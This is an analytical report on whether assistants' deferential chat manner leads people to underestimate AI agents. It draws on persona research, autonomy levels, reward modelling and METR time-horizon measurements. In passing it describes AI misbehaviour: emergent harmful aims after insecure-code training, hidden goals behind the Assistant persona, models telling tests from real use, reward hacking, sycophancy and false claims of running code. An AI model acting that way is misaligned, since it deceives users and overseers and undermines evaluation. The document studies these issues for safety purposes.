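# Deferential AI assistants and the underestimation of AI agents

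## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it and are then trained to answer people, a stage called post-training. Post-training makes the assistant helpful, modest, quick to apologise and inclined to do as the user asks. The same models are called AI agents when they run inside software that lets them carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. One hypothesis holds that the assistant's deferential manner in chat leads users and policymakers to underestimate what these agents can do and how much harm they could cause, and that the mistake gets worse as the agents become more independent. Nobody appears to have tested the whole hypothesis at once, and each piece of evidence bears on only one part of it.

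Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, appears in both roles. Anthropic credited its safeguards against misuse with allowing it to offer the model to all users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A subscriber can ask the model how to word an awkward email and get back a courteous draft with an offer to change it, after which the model does nothing more until the subscriber types again.

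*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an example of the other role. In it, 1,000 agents, all using an early version of the same model, spent 28.7 hours writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Staff gave the team 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. They made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. After that no researcher steered the work, although the lead received 19 automatic messages with the time remaining and encouragement to keep going. Someone who knew the model only from the email would have had little reason to expect this.

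### Persona, scaffold and autonomy

The deferential assistant persona is the modest, obliging, tool-like manner that a chat model shows its users. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, modesty is a trait of the character, and a modest character can have any level of ability.

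A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, memory and a goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the loop into three steps: gather context, take an action and observe the outcome. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) explains that the scaffold stands between the model and everything else. It converts emails, files and web pages into input that the model can process, then reads the model's output for commands and executes them. A line of text that a person would just read in a chat window can therefore delete a file when the model runs inside a scaffold.

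Models and scaffolds are separate products, and one model can run in several scaffolds. OpenAI reported that its teams used its model GPT-6 Astra with Codex, its coding agent, to turn three hours of camera footage into a finished video. Another company, Cognition, put the same model into the scaffold of its own agent, Devin.

Researchers have no agreed definition of "agent", a problem that Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey in *Defining AI Agents*. They point out that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the model direct its own process and tool use. Two people who answer a survey question about "AI agents" may have quite different systems in mind, so a useful question has to describe what the system does.

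Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person choosing or approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something developers decide, separately from the system's ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper ranks autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To hold ability constant across these levels, it imagines one agent, with the same model and tools, receiving the same request each time, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

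When the user is an operator, they plan the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the project over a longer stretch, asking for guidance along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but may not be able to take over directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents agents already in use, applies the same scale. It defines an approver, the second-highest level, as a user who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, and an observer, the highest, as a user who has no means of involvement.

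These levels rank autonomy without measuring how far apart the ranks are, so we can't say that an agent with an observer has twice the autonomy of one with a collaborator. They also leave out duration, and the Fermat run was long. But they do let us say that one deployment has more autonomy than another, which is nearly all the hypothesis requires.

### The four links

Spelled out, the hypothesis is a chain:

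1. Post-training gives chat models a deferential manner.
2. People who meet that manner take it as a sign of limited ability, or of little danger.
3. They carry this judgment over to agents that run on the same models.
4. The resulting error grows as the agents gain autonomy.

One link in the chain can hold and a later one still fail. People may well notice that an assistant is modest but conclude that it is careful and good at its job, so that its manner raises their opinion of its ability. Or they may think the chat assistant is harmless but see an agent with access to their bank account as a different sort of product, one they learned nothing about from chatting. An assistant's manner can influence policymakers only if they use chat assistants themselves or rely on people who do.

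Safety testing can involve a similar inference from chat to agent. Many tests describe hypothetical situations to a model in text and score its answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that testers can draw conclusions about agents from these scores only if they assume that the answers carry over to what the model does inside a scaffold. They call this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and think it doubtful, though they concede that the question is still open. A user who decides that an agent must be harmless because the chatbot is polite makes much the same inference informally. This inference would do no harm if conversation were a good guide to conduct. The hypothesis therefore requires, in addition to its claims about people, that the chatbot's manner be a poor guide to what the agent can and will do.

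It is also unclear where people encounter the deference. As stated, the claim is that deference in earlier chats affects how people later judge an agent. But an agent can also be deferential in its progress reports and requests for permission, and this could make people less cautious even without earlier chats. A study that varies the agent's own tone tests this second route, but doesn't show that people carry anything over from chats.

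### Ability, aims and danger

"Underestimating AI agents" covers at least three judgments. Perceived capability is what a person believes a system can do. Perceived goal-directedness is the extent to which the person believes the system's behaviour adapts and persists to bring about a particular outcome. People infer this from agency cues, which are observable features such as starting an action unprompted. A chat assistant that waits for each message offers few of these cues. Perceived risk is how likely and how serious the person believes harm from the system to be. Under-perception is a judgment of capability or risk that is lower than the evidence warrants.

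A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a capability, which is what a model would usually succeed at if it tried, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A programmer who has watched an agent rewrite a large program overnight may judge its capability correctly but misjudge its propensity, assuming that it would never go beyond its instructions. An official might instead regard the agent as a mere tool with no aims of its own and still rate the danger high, because criminals could use it.

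Perceived capability and perceived risk can even move in opposite directions. Someone who thinks an agent is incompetent may keep it away from the payroll system because it might make mistakes there. The second link says that people read deference as a sign of limited ability *or* little danger, but the first belief can raise perceived risk while the second lowers it. A study that finds lower ratings of ability therefore does not show that people also see less risk.

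### Measuring the error

Let P be perceived risk, R the risk that the evidence warrants, and a the level of autonomy, with P and R on a common scale from 0 to 100. The error in people's judgment is

E(a) = P(a) − R(a).

A negative E is under-perception. It says nothing about the cause, though. For that one needs the persona effect, the difference in judgment that the assistant's manner makes when the system's abilities stay fixed:

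D(a) = P(deferential, a) − P(neutral, a).

"Neutral" means the same system with a plain manner, neither humble nor boastful. The full hypothesis holds only if E is below zero (people underestimate the risk), D is below zero (the deferential manner lowers their estimate), and D falls further as a rises.

An example with invented numbers shows why the last demand is the hard one. Suppose that at low autonomy the warranted risk is 20, and people estimate it at 20 when the assistant's manner is neutral and at 15 when it is deferential. At high autonomy the warranted risk is 60, and people who meet the deferential manner estimate it at 30. Their error has grown from −5 to −30. Whether the persona is responsible depends on what people would have estimated at high autonomy had the manner been neutral, which a survey of ordinary users would never measure.

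| Invented case | R | P(neutral) | P(deferential) | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 20 | 20 | 15 | −5 | −5 |
| High autonomy, growing persona effect | 60 | 50 | 30 | −20 | −30 |
| High autonomy, failure to update | 60 | 35 | 30 | −5 | −30 |

If the neutral answer is 50, the persona effect has grown from −5 to −20 and the hypothesis holds. If the neutral answer is 35, the effect is still −5. In that case, people did not raise their estimates as the risk rose, and most would not have done so whatever the assistant's manner.

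A little algebra separates the two causes. For people who meet the deferential manner,

E(a) = D(a) + [P(neutral, a) − R(a)],

where the bracket is the error they would have made anyway. With a growing persona effect, the error of −30 splits into −20 from the manner and −10 from everything else. With a failure to update it splits into −5 and −25. The split has practical consequences. In the one case a company could remove two thirds of the error by giving its assistant a plainer manner, and in the other it could remove only a sixth.

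An experiment therefore needs at least four groups to test the growth claim: deferential and neutral manner, each at low and high autonomy. An experiment at a single level of autonomy can estimate D only at that level, so it can't show that D changes. A survey of how people see existing agents gives P, and also E if R is known, but not D.

A negative D does not guarantee a negative E either. Suppose the warranted risk is 60 and people say 80 when the assistant's manner is neutral, perhaps because they have films in mind. If the deferential manner lowers their estimate to 65, D is −15 and E is +5, and the estimate is more accurate than it was under the neutral manner.

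The choice of scale can also make D appear to grow, or hide its growth. In the low-autonomy case, the deferential manner lowers the neutral estimate by a quarter, from 20 to 15. Suppose it also lowers the estimate by a quarter at high autonomy, from 40 to 30. D has then doubled from −5 to −10, although people discount for the manner by the same proportion. This counts as growth when D is measured in points, as it is here, but not when it is measured in proportions, so a study should state which it uses. Rating scales can also create apparent growth because they have a lower limit. If people already rate a low-autonomy system close to zero, the deferential manner can't push the rating much lower, and D may seem to grow at high autonomy only because those ratings have more room to drop.

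The example also assumes that warranted risk rises with autonomy. It usually does, but it also depends on what the agent can reach. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool. It is highly autonomous but could do very little damage. The hypothesis is about capable models with powerful tools, for which less supervision means more opportunity for harm.

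### Why the warranted risk is in dispute

Researchers can at least compare beliefs about an agent's capability with how many tasks it completes, but they have no agreed value of R to compare beliefs about risk with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. It adds that tests before release have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that capabilities and deployment are growing faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks.

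Part of the difficulty is that R depends on the deployment as well as the model. In the Fermat run, each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access, and a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. The same thousand agents with an open internet connection and no checks would warrant a higher R at the same level of autonomy. Values matter too, because people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against frequent minor losses.

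The dispute affects E more than D. An experimenter can estimate D without any value for R by keeping the system fixed and varying only its manner. The same experiment can't establish E, because E depends on R. If people rate an agent's risk at 30, an analyst who puts R at 60 will conclude that they seriously underestimate the risk, while one who puts R at 25 will conclude that they slightly overestimate it.

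## How training produces a deferential assistant

A language model has no particular manner after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. To predict well, it has to track what the people in a text want and believe, so it can write a boastful character or a deferential one. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the model underneath Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any post-training, continued a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference.

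A prompt alone can make such a model act as an assistant. In 2021 researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the model continued the pattern, because the most likely next line in such a transcript is another helpful reply. Post-training makes the effect permanent. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an Assistant and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that replies they like become more likely.

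Ratings are one way to find out which replies people like. In a common method, people compare two replies, A and B, to the same request, and a second model learns a score r that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose raters choose the more courteous of two equally correct replies 60% of the time. The reward score then includes a bonus for courtesy of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the model to be courteous in every conversation, even if nobody writes a rule about politeness. A slight preference for confident answers would work the same way, so the same raters could produce a model that is both courteous and overconfident.

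Training on one kind of reply can also change other traits. On Marks and colleagues' account, each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is: what sort of character would answer this request in this way? For two candidate characters, the reasoning resembles Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(reply | character 1) / P(reply | character 2).

Say a timid helper would apologise after a mistake 80% of the time and a self-assured one 40%, and that the two start out equally likely. One training example with an apology makes the timid character twice as likely, and three make it eight times as likely. The model may then act timidly in situations that the training never covered. (The numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think that a strict version of this view, in which post-training does nothing except update such odds, is somewhat too strong.)

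Their best evidence for this kind of spread comes from research on misbehaviour. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This broader change did not appear when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because an obliging character would write bad code if asked. Their examples include no comparable experiment on apologies or modesty, so it remains a guess that training a model to use a humble tone makes it humble in general.

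### What the developers ask for

Developers also write down what the character should be like. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool". OpenAI wanted it to obey users and developers except in certain categories of request, and to limit the damage from its mistakes in ways that included expressing uncertainty.

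The Model Spec version of 29 October 2026 calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed rules on style and wants the model to follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The lines of authority remain. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. A new section on human oversight tells the model to stay correctable, to make errors and risks visible, and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them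 similar in philosophy and in practice, so the loss of the word "assistant" should not matter much.

OpenAI has been asking for more initiative from its models. A September 2025 entry in its *Model Release Notes* compares an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope. The agent may take only the actions, pursue only the subgoals and incur only the costs that the user has accepted, explicitly or implicitly, and it should prefer steps that it can undo. Within that scope, it need not keep asking for permission. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in details while controlling side effects. The announcement of the October revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, goes a bit further and asks for good judgment in situations that the instructions don't address.

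The Spec doesn't instruct models to be modest about their abilities either. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and the October version defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that played down or exaggerated its abilities would fall short of that standard.

Anthropic's equivalent document is Claude's constitution. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character, one that the model could not just pick up from fiction, where the best-known AIs include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. They think developers may have to supply traits such as real uncertainty about its own nature, comfort with being switched off or modified, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. OpenAI's rule against evading shutdown is aimed at much the same conduct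 as Anthropic's hope that Claude will be comfortable with it, though OpenAI presents this as a limit on what the model may do and Anthropic presents it as part of Claude's character. In both cases the assistant defers to human control, which it could do while being blunt and confident.

All of this describes aims, and OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In March 2026 it published a set of tests to measure how closely they follow it (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). In April 2025, training produced more deference than OpenAI had asked for when an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to their developers' specifications, cites this well-known failure as a breach of OpenAI's own rules.

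### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Even a perfectly deferential Assistant would be poor evidence about the whole system if something else were steering it. Marks and colleagues leave open whether this is the case, and they describe a range of views on where the system's agency is located. By agency they mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome.

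At one extreme, the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, holds that the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. The opposite view holds that the model is something like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own, so any goals in the output belong to the character. An intermediate possibility is that post-training produces a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If a company trained for user engagement, this mechanism might keep switching to whichever character held the user's attention, even though no single character had that aim.

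One of their experiments shows how hard it is to tell these apart. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's voice that offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means a probability question about dice, and tails means a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. A neutral predictor should write heads and tails about equally often, but Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants with other tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it kept favouring the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training stayed near 50%.

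So the Assistant's preferences affected text it was not supposed to be writing. This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, which would fit the shoggoth view, or that the character's traits have leaked into everything the model writes, which would fit the operating-system view. Other observations fit the second reading better. When the researchers typed a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a data file, with no sign of a goal. Marks and colleagues don't think these results settle much. They did not find that their explanatory model made worse predictions during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they expect that even more post-training could create agency outside any character.

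If the operating-system view is right, people could learn most of what there is to know about an agent by learning about the Assistant, which would make underestimating it less likely. Tone still wouldn't be a good guide, because a character can be polite and also determined.

### The Assistant axis

Researchers have found a trace of this character inside models. A model's activations are the long vector of numbers that its artificial neurons produce as it processes text. In a project that Anthropic reported on, researchers prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost, and recorded the activations over many replies. Anyone can download these three models. None of them is a current leading model or a version of Claude or GPT.

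The researchers then looked for the direction in which the characters' vectors differed most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. In all three models, that direction ran from characters like the trained Assistant to characters quite unlike it. They defined the Assistant axis itself more directly, as the average difference between the Assistant's activations and those of the other characters:

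u = v(Assistant) − average of v(other characters).

The further a model's activations point along u, the more Assistant-like the model is at that moment. The axis looked very similar in the models before post-training, when therapists, consultants and coaches were already at the Assistant's end. Post-training therefore seems to have based the Assistant on a type of person the models had learned from human writing.

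Pushing the models' activations along the axis towards the Assistant made them resist prompts to play someone else. Pushing the other way led some to invent names, human life stories and years of professional experience, and a strong enough push made the models write mystical, poetic prose whatever the prompt. Conversations also moved them along the axis. In thousands of simulated chats, coding kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about the nature of AI moved them steadily away. Users caused this drift by making emotional disclosures, or by pressing the model to reflect on itself and complaining that it was still hedging.

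The researchers also measured a model's normal range along the axis and intervened only when its activations were about to leave that range. This roughly halved the rate of harmful responses across 1,100 attempts to elicit them by giving models a persona. The models' scores on tests of ability did not fall, so character and ability are separable to at least that extent.

The axis is good evidence that post-training settles on a stable, professional helper, but almost no evidence of whether that helper is deferential or humble. The roles nearest the Assistant are evaluator, consultant and analyst. None of these is a servant, and people pay consultants partly for confident advice. The finding about coding may apply to agents, since many of them write code, but it comes from chats with simulated users, not from models in a scaffold.

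### How humble are assistants?

"Deferential" bundles together several habits that need not go together: waiting for instructions, asking permission, apologising, crediting the user, hedging and disclaiming abilities.

Waiting is the most reliable of these behaviors and has the least to do with character. A chat program runs the model only when the user sends a message, so any persona would wait, even a bossy one. In a scaffold the model doesn't wait, as in the Fermat run. Asking permission does depend on training, but OpenAI has been reducing how often its models do it. In March 2026 it advertised GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing less back and forth with the user.

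Assistants also apologise, though their apologies can be empty. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly concluded in its private reasoning that it does, but told the user "No", then reversed itself and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues suspect that it had picked up a habit of answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. The apology reveals little about its ability to add. Giving users too much credit, as GPT-4o did, is also a poor guide to ability, because a model can praise a bad idea whether or not it could have come up with a better one.

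Product decisions change how much an assistant hedges. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", correcting for too much caution and too much certainty. Two weeks later it reduced closing lines that begin "If you want…". In January it had made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Users can also set the tone, including its warmth. Someone who judged AI by one assistant's manner in 2025 may have been reacting to a setting that OpenAI has since changed.

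A user could take a model's claim that it can't do something literally, but such claims are not always reliable. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who sincerely doesn't know. The user reads the same denial either way, even though the model still has the knowledge. Marks and colleagues advise developers against training models to make false denials, because the Assistant may become a character who is willing to lie.

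Most of the recorded mistakes are overestimates, in which an assistant claims abilities it lacks. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and blamed errors on miscopying a number from the screen. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the human characters that the Assistant draws on. A human programmer can run code on a laptop, so the Assistant writes as if it could too. These are striking examples from 2025 models, not a measurement of how often such claims occur.

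Overconfidence can be measured by comparing the chance of success a model states with how often it succeeds. A model that puts its chances at 90% on each of 100 tasks and completes 60 is overconfident by 30 percentage points, however politely it phrased the forecast. Common ways of scoring answers encourage overconfidence. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" scores better. A model trained under the first rule learns to answer every question, and it can do so while sounding very humble.

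There is one reason to expect errors in the opposite direction. Marks and colleagues note that later chatbots are trained on text about earlier ones, which appears to influence how they present themselves. A new model could then claim an old model's limits and so actually undersell its abilities. It is not known how often this happens.

Assistants have not been especially modest about AI in general either. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, 2025) compares how people and seven language models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, answered a survey on attitudes to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026), which covers what appears to be the published version, reports that the models were more positive than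 the people and that the researchers think constant exposure could slowly shift public opinion. GPT-4 and Bard date from 2023, so current assistants may answer differently. Optimism about AI is also not a claim about one's own skill. But if the result still holds, an assistant could give people the impression that AI will be powerful and will turn out well, which would lower their sense of risk even if the assistant never understated what AI can do.

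The first step in the argument, that post-training makes chat models deferential, therefore holds in part: training makes them obliging, but it is doubtful that it makes them modest. Developers train models to follow instructions and accept correction, and users do encounter apologies and, at times, flattery. The claim that assistants understate what they can do is mostly an assumption, and OpenAI's written rules and the best-known errors both count against it. If the chat manner does lead people to underestimate agents, the more likely cause is that assistants wait for instructions and follow them, which people may take as a sign that they can do nothing more.

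## What the same model does inside an agent scaffold

A scaffold runs the model again as soon as it has the result of the last step. In outline, the program is short:

```
history = [goal]
while time and budget remain:
    action = model(history)       # read the goal and history, choose a step
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = run_tool(action)     # search files, edit code, run a test
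    history = history + [action, result]
```

The model appears only in the third line, and the rest is ordinary software.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the owner asks an agent to find and fix the fault. The model outputs a command to search for the files that handle payments, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the resulting list to the history. The model opens the most likely file, finds that the program resends a payment whenever the bank is slow to respond, and removes that step. It then runs the shop's tests, and two fail. The scaffold adds the error messages to the history, so on the next pass the model reads them alongside its change and can try a different repair.

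After several hundred steps, the history may be too long for the model to read at once. Some scaffolds then replace the older steps with a summary, while others let the model keep notes in a file and reread them. If the summary or notes leave out a repair that failed, the agent may well try it again. The agent can also start a sub-agent, a second copy of the loop with an empty history and a narrower goal, such as searching three months of payment records for double charges. The sub-agent may read thousands of lines and return one paragraph, which keeps the main agent's history short.

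The owner could instead have pasted the payment file into a chat and asked what was wrong with it. A good answer would show that the model can read code and find a fault, but not whether it would notice that its first repair had failed, give up a wrong explanation, or keep track of what it had tried four hours earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to have more trouble with stringing actions together than with single steps.

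A model that repairs its own mistakes can finish far more long tasks than one that doesn't. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins the work, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If it never corrects a mistake, it finishes the task 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. A second model that makes mistakes at the same rate but repairs nine in ten of them leaves an uncorrected mistake in only one step in a thousand, so it finishes 0.999^100 of the time, or about 90%. A user who saw only single replies could not tell the two models apart, and could as easily overestimate the first as underestimate the second.

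### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs to complete tasks on which the agent is expected to succeed in half its attempts. METR runs the model in a scaffold six times on each task, with limits on time and the amount of text. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

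METR fits a curve to the results. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives the formula that METR uses for other success rates:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b).

An agent with h = 16 hours and b = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, because 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25 and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.1. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be 4 hours. With b = 0.6, the 90% horizon is only about 25 minutes, but the agent would still complete about 40% of tasks that take a person 32 hours. A newspaper could truthfully report either that this agent can do two days' work or that it can do an hour and a half's, and the two reports would give readers very different ideas of it.

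The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent only a few. Likewise, the 28.7 hours of the Fermat run don't show how difficult it was. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A thousand-hour task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

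GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two users could therefore give it equally long jobs and come away with opposite opinions of it.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of an employee's work. The people METR times are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score.

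Measurements for the best models have become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

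The human times are uncertain too. METR's calculation treats them as exact, although some come from a single attempt and others are a researcher's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without that assumption. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. We can therefore be much more confident that agents are improving fast than about exactly what today's best agent can do.

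The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

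People who measure agents professionally can also underestimate them. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, and Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February, and in March she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She had based her forecast on the trend since 2019 and raised it a little in case progress was speeding up, so an assistant's modest manner is unlikely to explain her error.

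### Work that is hard to check

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers a wider range of work. The researchers tested public models on skills that matter for automating AI research, and concluded that these skills are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

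Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, which would mean an eightfold increase each year. That figure presumably describes recent models, since the 2019 to 2025 trend Cotra used was less than a fourfold increase each year.

The models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues asked them to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful. The change in rating is progress, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate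 a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Evaluators also have to use fewer tasks when the tasks are harder. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and evaluated it on five tasks. One was a contest in AI research on a limited budget, and another drew on a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Five long tasks may reveal more about research ability than a hundred short ones, but they are a weak basis for fitting a curve.

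*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, even though the six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch is one small and unusual employer, and a model can miss its standard and still be very useful to the person doing the job.

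The agents in the Fermat run nonetheless finished their proof in little more than a day. One likely reason for the contrast is that an agent using Lean soon learns whether a step works and can build on it, while no program can check halfway through a research memo whether the agent has picked the wrong question. Easy checking also helps in training, because developers can automatically reward correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

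Ramez Naam, a critic of the time-horizon forecasts, thinks the gap between horizons estimated from benchmarks and those from companies' internal data is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) starts from a conversion of scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons, which puts the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's data on its agents' internal work gave a horizon of about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's gave about 9 minutes, 177 times shorter. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the gaps narrowed to 33 and 41 times, respectively.

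These ratios probably exaggerate the problem. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation into the range where METR distrusts even its own measurements. Real work also includes requests that nobody could carry out as written, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests were like that, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Anthropic may also be ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

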